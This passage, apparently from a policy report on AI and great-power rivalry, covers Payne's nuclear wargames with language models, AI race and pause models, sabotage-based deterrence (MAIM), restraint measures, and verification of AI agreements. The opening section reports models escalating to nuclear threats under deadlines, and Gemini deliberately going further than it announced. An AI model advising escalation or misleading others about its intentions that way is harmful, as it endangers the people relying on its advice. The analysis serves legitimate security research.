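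GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline matters most for predictability. In games without a deadline, its escalation typically peaked at 175 points, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with one, the typical peak was 900. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint lost badly. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was winning on turn 11 and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities. In another, Gemini noted in its reasoning that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Israel's analysts had been in a similar position after the false alarm of May 1973.

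Gemini came closest to the madman strategy, describing its unpredictability as a tool and going further than it had announced at every level of escalation. It won the fewest games, and its opponents rated its word "not credible" 21% of the time, against 8% for Claude. That is slight evidence against the strategy. Some of the talk of madness came from Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

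The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. In one scenario, each leader was told that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Models that followed these incentives may have been playing the game well, and their choices are weak evidence of what they would advise a real president. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

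Even so, if a change in framing can alter a model's recommendations as much as his results suggest, a rival's conduct in calm times is a weaker guide to what its AI advisers will recommend in an emergency. Foreign analysts will rarely know how an official worded the question. The danger that AI agents will act without orders is a separate problem.

If a rival's leaders take advice from an AI model, an analyst with access to the same model can give it the same crisis a thousand times and count the answers, which is impossible with a human adviser. Many Chinese models are free to download, and anyone can rent the leading American ones, although a defence ministry may use a special version with secret data. Leaders may also ignore the advice, so the experiment could narrow a forecast only for governments that rely on the model.

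Using a model to forecast a rival adds the risk that the model itself will mirror-image. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor judgement, although Claude's reasoning showed that it was deliberate. If both governments consulted models trained on much the same books about the Cold War, they could easily make the same mistakes about each other, and agreement between their forecasts would be weak evidence that they were right. An analyst who uses such a model should at least give it each crisis twice, with and without a deadline, and widen her estimate if the answers differ.

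## Using the estimate to choose between racing, deterrence and restraint

A government worried about a rival's AI can try to stay ahead of it, threaten to disable its most dangerous projects, or promise not to abuse a lead of its own. These strategies depend on different beliefs about the rival, so a wrong estimate may do little harm under one and great harm under another.

### How beliefs about a rival enter a race model

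Most formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster for everyone.

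A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its *enmity* toward that team, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad it would be to lose to them. A government can use its estimate of a rival's intent to set this number. Suppose it would be as content with a restrained rival's safe win as with its own, but considers domination by an aggressive rival as bad as a disaster. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is aggressive, its enmity is 0.3.

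Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everyone's. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their model gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity on both sides | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
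|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands gains too little from cutting safety to justify the risk. Suppose that enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.75, which gives it a score (capability minus safety) of 0.75. If both know both capabilities, the follower can beat that score by choosing a safety of 0.5, and it would rather win with a 50% chance of disaster than lose. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the follower could not overtake it even with no safety at all. In this example, accurate intelligence on both sides raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 80%.

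If the follower's capability were only 0.5, the same knowledge would help, because the leader would see that it could take full safety precautions and still win. Information is therefore dangerous mainly when the teams are close in capability and each dreads losing to the other.

The example also shows that the follower's beliefs matter most. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals the capability gap between the teams divided by the follower's enmity. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 if the follower is sure the leader is aggressive, and about 0.67 if the follower thinks there is a 30% chance of that. So a leading state that reassures its rival makes its own AI safer, whatever it thinks of the rival.

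People in an experiment behaved much as the model suggests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Risk attitudes alone did not explain their choices.

More teams raise the risk of disaster. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 60% even if no team has any information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though few of those programmes could have competed with the leading laboratories.

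Governments still have reasons to spy on one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. A frightened government that knows nothing about its rival may also assume that the rival is just behind, or ahead. But an analyst who reports that the gap has almost closed should expect this to increase the pressure to cut safety, and should say so in the report.

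### Chance, catastrophe and the case for a pause

In Armstrong's model, the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager assume instead that a better position only raises a state's chance of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. Information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because it calms the race when the states learn that they are far apart but drives them to cut safety when they learn that they are close.

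Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in two states' own interest to pause work on superintelligence. Each state either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. Four quantities determine the choice:

- the gap in capability between the states;
- the winner's advantage, from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when it gets nothing;
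- uncertainty about the technology, which makes a lead count for less;
- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence.

The winner's advantage plays the same role as enmity, so analysts can also set its value from an estimate of intent. The important addition is the cost of losing control. Armstrong and colleagues treated total defeat by a hated rival and a disaster for everyone as equally bad. Roussel and colleagues allow the disaster to be worse, and measure how much worse in units of the difference between winning safely and being dominated.

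For two evenly matched states, with the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Chance that the rival is aggressive | Cost of losing control at which a state pauses if the rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Any | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 8.9 |

A government that is sure its rival is aggressive, and puts the cost of losing control at 3, will pause if it expects the rival to pause and race if it expects the rival to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of *Trust*. If the cost is below 1.6, both states race whatever they expect (*Preemption*), and if it is above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect (*Safe Harmony*). If the government is only 30% sure that its rival is aggressive, it will pause at a cost of 3 even if the rival races.

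When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome becomes possible, called *Subversion*, in which the leader pauses while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, and each state is sure that the other is aggressive, this happens at costs between about 1.4 and 3.6. A leader could therefore make a bad mistake by assuming that a weaker rival shares its caution.

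The model generously assumes that a state that pauses can still win the race, and that its AI is then completely safe. In effect, it compares careful development with careless development and assumes that enough care removes the risk. If careful development still carried a 10% risk, the gain from pausing would be much smaller. The model also leaves out the benefits of superintelligence that both states would lose in a true halt.

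Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more attractive. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American polls and official steps from 2023 to 2025, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It includes little about Chinese leaders, whose fear matters just as much. The warning in *Qiushi* that AI could threaten human survival is more relevant, though it did not call for a slowdown. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

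In the usual case for racing, the rival's intent, goal stability and predictability don't matter because the race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this model in *Against racing to AGI*. They think its supporters overestimate what the winner gains, understate the risks of haste, and forget that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Their last argument depends most on the rival's intent. If Beijing is mainly spreading AI through its economy, an American sprint could give it a reason to start racing.

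The risk of attack also depends on how quickly AI gives its owner power. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine two nations, one permanently behind the other. The weaker nation must choose between waiting and trying to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, it has little reason to attack, because the leader's progress never threatens it with an unacceptable loss. If AI suddenly brings a decisive advantage, attacking may look like the lesser evil. An analyst who is sure of a rival's aims could still misjudge the danger if one government expects gradual gains and the other expects a sudden advantage.

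### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the weaker nation's incentive to attack as a deterrent, with states threatening to disable any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

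Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or destroy everyone if it lost control of it. Other states would therefore try to stop it in either case. They most fear an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. They think large AI data centres are much easier to disrupt than to protect, so a state bidding for dominance must expect its project to fail. They therefore think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers.

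They describe a ladder of responses that rises from spying through covert interference and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to:

- tell each other what would provoke each step;
- build large data centres away from cities;
- refrain from fortifying them, much as the 1972 ABM Treaty limited missile defences;
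- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless states;
- let rivals inspect enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary online service.

MAIM seems to spare analysts from judging whether a rival would use a decisive advantage benignly, which Rosato thinks they cannot do. The answer doesn't matter if no state is allowed to gain such an advantage, and even a well-meaning rival might lose control of its AI. But MAIM still requires analysts to know many other things.

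- *The rival's progress.* They need to know how close it is to an intelligence recursion, whether it has a second project in hiding, and how much delay an attack would cause. The difficulty of observing better algorithms makes all of these harder.
- *Its red lines.* They need to know which of their own government's projects the rival would attack, and whether it understands what would provoke an attack on its own.
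- *Its reactions.* They need to judge whether the rival believes the threat and whether it would respond by stopping, hiding its work or striking back. They also have to guess whether it would take an ordinary technical failure for sabotage.

Predicting how a rival would react means forecasting what a few leaders would do in a situation nobody has faced, which is the kind of forecast forecasters have had least practice making. MAIM therefore requires judgements about the rival's fear, resolve and tolerance of risk instead of a judgement about its aims.

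### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is an unmistakable red line, and early-warning systems can usually detect it and identify who launched it. An AI project advances in small steps, perhaps out of sight. If the share of a laboratory's research done by AI systems rises from 20% this year to 90% a few years later, no particular percentage is an obvious reason for war. They also doubt that sabotage would reliably work, because a state can rebuild data centres and move its training elsewhere.

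Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat works, since rivals may not have wanted to attack it. But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack. If vague nuclear threats deter attacks on power grids, they may also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

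Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Even a few months would be tight, because agencies would have to notice the recursion, convince their leaders and agree on a response. American agencies took four years to accept that Gorbachev had changed Soviet aims.

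*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND paper by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticises MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that a state loses about as much by stopping its own AI programme as by having a rival disable it. Suppose a programme is worth 100 and sabotage has a 70% chance of ending it. Stopping yields 0, while continuing yields 30 on average. Sabotage deters only if its success brings a further loss of more than about 43, because 70% of 43 is roughly 30. A threat that large would probably have to include damage beyond the data centre, and the rival might well treat it as a threat of war.

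Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and the threat could push it towards less dangerous methods. They add that if it still refused inspections and hardened its sites, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. Hardening is weaker evidence than this suggests, because a restrained state that feared sabotage would harden its sites too, which is the security dilemma again. The likelihood ratio for hardening might be only slightly above 1.

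RAND researchers also fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance instead, and that premature attacks are a danger in any race to superintelligence. They are right that MAIM did not create the danger, but a government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that has not. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that case is a poor guide to US-China relations because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

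The case for MAIM is stronger on attribution. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing the attacker, so the victim must know who attacked, whereas MAIM works by making a project fail, even if nobody learns who was responsible. However, a victim that doesn't know who was responsible might take revenge on the wrong state.

Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the United States was only about six months ahead of China when they wrote, that China could probably steal leading models, and that nuclear forces might survive an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI speeds up AI research, could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap. Nobody has evidence that would settle the dispute. MAIM's credibility depends on the answer, because leaders are unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop a project they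 think would only make a rival richer.

Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative in which the United States protects its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation against sabotage. They admit this is risky, but they do not think it obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. But if Beijing feared American domination, this strategy would give it most of the evidence it expected.

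### Promising restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja write that states cannot trust rivals not to use a superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn that trust. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would keep developing AI and could stay ahead, so it would give up much less than it would by pausing if the rival turned out to be hostile.

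Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would be extremely costly even if the United States won it. They point out that Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of the best chance of winning a war. Besides the diplomacy, chip deposits and rules for AI models described earlier, they suggest these measures:

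| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | They would help decide how to use a lead | Rivals may not notice the record, and power may change the person |
| Require audits and a public procedure before anyone removes limits from government AI | Officials could not quietly switch the limits off | The cost to an official of breaking the rules is small |
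| Show more members of Congress the secret programmes for AI-derived weapons | The government could hide less | The change may suggest that such weapons are close |
| Make the president consult Congress before a first strike | Congress could object in time | A fast automated attack might fall outside the legal definition of war |
| Build limits into AI hardware | Models could not acquire certain dangerous abilities | The technology may take years, and general research could still lead to weapons |
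| Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | They could not start a war | Either side might deceive the sensors, and ordinary weapons would remain |
| Automatically disable key American systems after an American first strike | Aggression would carry an immediate penalty | A false alarm could trigger the penalty |

The first four need no new technology, but they may be the least convincing. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as one in which American forces fight for more than a week, but an AI-assisted attack might take an hour and involve no soldiers. The president can in some circumstances inform only eight members of Congress about covert action, instead of the full intelligence committees. The Trump administration also held that it did not need Congress's approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. A Chinese analyst would therefore discount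 any new rule that left such exceptions open.

Automatic penalties have a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under a UN resolution, sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Although no state could veto the sanctions' return, they still depended on other states to enforce them. Patell and Guest's version would act directly on American data centres or weapons, so it would be more credible if someone agreed to build it.

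They think that very unlikely today because it would mean surrendering part of American sovereignty, and they are not sure the United States should agree. They also concede that no single measure would be enough, and that all of them together would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. A rival might exploit the process by demanding further commitments unrelated to its survival. They leave open how China or other states could make similar promises, and whether restraint works better than preserving a balance of power.

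Restraint is most useful with a rival that is close behind and fears the leader, which is also the most dangerous kind of rival in a race model. If that rival became less afraid, both it and the leader would have less reason to cut safety. Restraint can also be combined with parts of MAIM. Leaving data centres unfortified, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would be a credible signal of restraint, because a state planning to dominate others would lose more by exposing its project than a state with no such plan.

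### Choosing when the estimate may be wrong

A government can compare measures by working out how much each would have to lower the chance of war to be worthwhile. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 from a preventive war, as in the earlier examples. A package of diplomacy, public rules and greater oversight that reduces its payoff by 0.3 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of war by more than 1.5 percentage points. A deposit of chips that reduces its payoff by 10 would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points, so it makes sense only if war is already more likely than not.

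The modest package is a good choice under most estimates of the rival, because it gives up little if the rival is aggressive. Racing at the expense of safety is much harder to justify. It requires confidence that the rival is aggressive and close behind, and that losing to it would be almost as bad as losing control of the AI. Threats of sabotage make most sense against a visible project that could give its owner a decisive advantage, and are most dangerous when analysts are unsure what they are observing.

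The table is written from a leading state's point of view. That state's beliefs about its rival affect how it carries out each strategy as well as which one it chooses. For example, a government can race carefully if it trusts its rival but will hurry if it fears that rival.

| Hypothesis about the rival | Strategy | If the hypothesis is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive:** it would use a lead to dominate | Race | The leader may stay ahead, but with less safety and a greater risk of attack | It frightens a restrained rival and risks catastrophe for no reason |
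| | Deterrence | The rival may slow down, hide its project or strike back | The leader may sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict |
| | Restraint | An attack is less likely, but the rival keeps trying to catch up | Fear falls on both sides, and both can afford more safety |
| **Restrained but afraid:** it races because it fears the leader | Race | The lead grows, and so does the rival's fear | An aggressive rival may cut safety and overtake a careful leader |
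| | Deterrence | Both accept slower progress, and the main danger is a false alarm | Mild threats fail, and the leader may notice too late |
| | Restraint | The leader lowers the risk of war at little cost | The rival uses the calm to catch up, and gains more if the measures weakened the leader's defences |
| **Not seeking superintelligence:** it wants AI mainly for its economy | Race | The leader runs against nobody and may persuade the rival to join in | A large lead gives some protection against a secret project |
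| | Deterrence | There is little to deter, and threats may convince the rival that superintelligence is worth having | Spying on the rival may reveal the secret project in time |
| | Restraint | The rival has less reason to start racing | The leader's promise does nothing to stop the secret project |

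## Designing verification that reduces doubt about intent

Racing, deterrence and restraint can all go wrong if the rival has a secret project. *Verification*, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, reduces that risk. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, inspectors could check that the runs they knew of were small enough, and search for others. They could not find out how either government would use AI in ten years, or whether it would soon leave the agreement.

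The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show that knowing the size of a rival's forces does not reveal whether it will stay in an agreement. Britain, Japan, the United States and others agreed to limit their large warships. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the treaties needed no inspectors because battleships take years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would reveal any serious cheating. The treaties held down spending on big ships for over a decade. But politics in Japan changed, and in 1934 its government gave notice that it was leaving the treaty system.

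Coe and Vaynman argue that, with enough monitoring, it does not matter whether the other side has hostile aims, because the monitoring side would detect cheating at once and respond. This is true only while the agreement lasts and if the limit covers what makes the rival dangerous.

### Why thorough monitoring can be dangerous

A state could always prove that it was keeping to an arms limit by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States rarely do this, and Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state might arm in secret and a rival might monitor it.

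Suppose a year of secret work costs a state 2 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 200 more to it than being caught. The expected gain from cheating is then 18 a year. If the rival catches the state, or the finished weapon appears, the state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 30. For the expected loss to match the expected gain, inspectors need a 56% chance of noticing a year's unfinished work. If better technology raised the chance of success from 10% to 12%, they would need a 70% chance. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of detection the *transparency requirement*.

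Verification must also meet a *security requirement*, which is that inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Inspectors who enter a base to look for banned weapons also learn how its guards work and which other weapons it holds. If the most access that the inspected state can safely allow gives inspectors a 50% chance of detection, no agreement is possible, although both sides would gain from one.

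Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office also had the job of hiding weapons work, so the inspectors had good reason to go there. But Saddam also had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

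American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons. If a government hiding weapons would refuse entry 90% of the time, and an innocent but frightened one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a refusal should raise a 50% suspicion only to 60%. An analyst who overlooked the fear and assumed that an innocent government would refuse 10% of the time would raise it to 90%. Even perfect inspections would have left doubt about Saddam's aims, because he planned to restart the weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

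Negotiators can sometimes design verification that limits how much sensitive technology each side exposes. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles that ended in the 1987 treaty, the United States at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. It later proposed to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing technical details of the others. Moscow could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

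Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in interwar attempts to limit armies and air forces, when Britain opposed inspections that would have exposed how poorly prepared it was. They note that the arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this does not mean the trade-off caused that much spending, since they look at only some of the negotiations.

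Domestic politics may matter more than Coe and Vaynman allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Coe and Vaynman would reply that hawks can block an agreement only because offering them intrusive inspections is too dangerous. The gap between three and seven is hard to explain that way, because Khrushchev had already agreed to let inspectors in.

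### Does AI fit the trade-off?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses, makes the trade-off worse. They point to *distinguishability*, which is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civil one, and *integration*, which is how widely the technology is used across a country's economy and armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise and is separate from civil industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, so inspectors must look closely to tell which, and may see a company's trade secrets in the process.

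Daley puts AI between the two. A data centre with thousands of advanced chips is large and needs a lot of power and cooling, so it is easier to find than a germ laboratory. But the same data centre may do commercial, scientific, intelligence and military work. To check that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those facts would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

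Better verification tools do not necessarily reduce doubt about intent. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that information that helps a state check an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley thinks AI could turn this into a vicious circle. Software that finds banned training runs in harmless-looking data can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from the same data. The inspected state therefore hands over less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.

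The trade-off therefore applies to AI, but less severely than to germ weapons if the agreement covers only very large training runs. Daley gives the example of an agreement to declare such runs in advance, which would leave both sides free to carry them out. He concedes that even this would appeal mainly to states that do not expect a lead to be decisive. A leading state that hoped for a decisive strategic advantage would lose by giving warning.

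### Six layers of verification

The most detailed plan for checking an AI agreement comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. It covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it did with them, and inspectors would then have four things to check:

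- that the declared training and use of AI models took place as described;
- that the models, data and code obey the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test;
- that the declared data centres are not also doing something large and undeclared;
- that there are no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues propose six *layers*, or sets of methods, each of which could in principle cover all four checks by itself.

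| Layer | What it checks | How it protects secrets | Readiness | How it would deal with hidden data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that each chip ran | Agreed software reads the records and releases only a verdict | Years away; rivals could probably hack today's features | Chips stop working without regular approval |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Both sides examine the devices and restrict what they can send out | Years away; the best version needs redesigned hardware | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrapyard |
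| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether a site uses more power than its declared work needs | A separate, jointly guarded computer reruns samples of the work | Years away; small violations could hide in the margin of error | Tamper-proof servers block unapproved work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Staff may disclose only agreed matters | Usable soon, with unclear results | Builders and operators report the site |
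| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in their answers | Interviewers keep to agreed questions | Usable soon, with unclear results | Staff give the site away by mistake |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies and intercepts can reach | Hardly at all | In use already | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking |

Satellite photographs, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings would add to these layers. A state that built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites would probably have to hire one of the few firms that know how, and the firm's employees might reveal it.

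Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state planning to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to evade, so the system is roughly as good as the weakest of its four checks. The weakest is probably the search for hidden data centres. Locked chips would help, but only after the parties had traced the factories and the millions of older chips already in use.

The security record of ordinary chips is also poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security chip made by Intel. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used existing chip features to run safety tests without exposing either the tests or the model. The pilot provided useful experience, but it had Anthropic's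 cooperation, which a government determined to cheat would not give.

The three layers that rely on people are the most ready to use. They work because many people know what a large AI project is doing. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's Gemini models list 1,254. But fewer people may know as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent", but these three seem less so, because a state could weaken them all at once by confining a secret project to a few dozen loyal, closely watched people.

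### The Oxford scheme and the state of the technology

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make harsher assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for their most secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. They then judge what governments could verify now and after five years of serious effort.

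| Agreement | Now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

In one verification scheme for data centres, inspectors would install simple, single-purpose hardware at each site, and the parties would jointly build another data centre that both could examine. This shared data centre would run the checks on encrypted information, so each side would learn whether the other had kept the rules without seeing its models. States would use their own satellites and spies to track a rival's overall investment in computing and power. That could point them towards an undeclared site, but Harack and colleagues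 think such methods reveal little reliable detail about what the computers are doing. Undeclared sites would also be much harder to find if training can be spread over small sites, because no single building would stand out.

The two papers agree that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within some years if they paid for the work. Their conclusions are not independent, because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both papers. Neither team has built a complete system and tested it against attacks.

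Work from 2026 has not closed that gap. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but warns that this does not show a whole system could keep secrets from a hostile state. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods as a possible guide for AI. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has had decades to refine its methods.

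### What clean inspections prove

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is breaking a limit on training runs. Each inspection has a 40% chance of finding the evidence if China is cheating, and inspectors never accuse an honest state. Of 1,000 states in China's position, 300 would be cheating. The first inspection would miss 180 of them and clear all 700 honest states. After one clean inspection, her estimate should therefore fall to 180 out of 880, or about 20%.

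That calculation assumes that the cheating happens where inspectors look. If half of the cheating states would instead use a hidden data centre that inspectors never visit, her estimate falls much more slowly.

| Clean inspections | Chance of cheating if inspectors visit the right sites | Chance of cheating if half of cheaters use a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 2 | 13% | 23% |
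| 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 5 | 3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18% |

With hidden sites, even a thousand clean inspections would leave her estimate that the rival is cheating at about 18%. If every cheater used a hidden site, her estimate should stay at 30%, because inspections would come up clean whether or not the rival was cheating. A trick that always fools the inspectors' instruments has the same effect. After a few visits, money is better spent searching for hidden sites. If a search with a 50% chance of finding any hidden data centre found nothing, her estimate would fall from 18% to about 10%.

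Real inspections also raise false alarms. If an honest state has a 5% chance of one at each inspection, it has a 40% chance of at least one over ten inspections. Suppose an alarm sounds after the analyst has lowered her estimate of the chance of cheating to 5%. An alarm is eight times as likely from a cheater as from an honest state, so she should raise her estimate to about 30%. That justifies a closer look, but not sanctions. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitoring side should ask for an explanation before moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks or a temporary pause at the site.

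### From compliance to intent

Even if the analyst were certain that China was keeping the limit, she would learn only a little about its aims. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that China is aggressive, and that under the monitoring in place, 80% of aggressive states and 98% of restrained ones would comply for a year. A year of compliance would lower her estimate to 26%. Better monitoring would lower it less, because a larger share of aggressive states would comply for fear of discovery. Without good monitoring, compliance would reveal more about China's aims, but she would not know whether China was complying.

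Conduct that the inspections do not force is more informative. Beijing might stay in the agreement when it had a legal right to leave, or agree to lower the limit after better algorithms had made it too loose. The most informative conduct would be continued compliance after it had taken the lead, which is much better evidence than compliance while it was behind because of the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. If 80% of restrained states and 30% of aggressive ones would stay in the agreement after taking the lead, staying would lower her estimate of the probability that Beijing is aggressive from 30% to 14%.

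Verification shortens the period over which Washington has to predict China's aims. A government that wanted to break the limit would have to either cheat and risk discovery or close its data centres to inspectors, which would itself be a warning. If a dangerous project took two years and inspectors noticed it within three months, Washington would have at least 21 months to respond. But Daley points out that if inspectors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided no warning.

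### Soviet germ weapons under a treaty without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its germ weapons in 1969, and Western governments thought them of little military use, so they accepted a ban they could not check.

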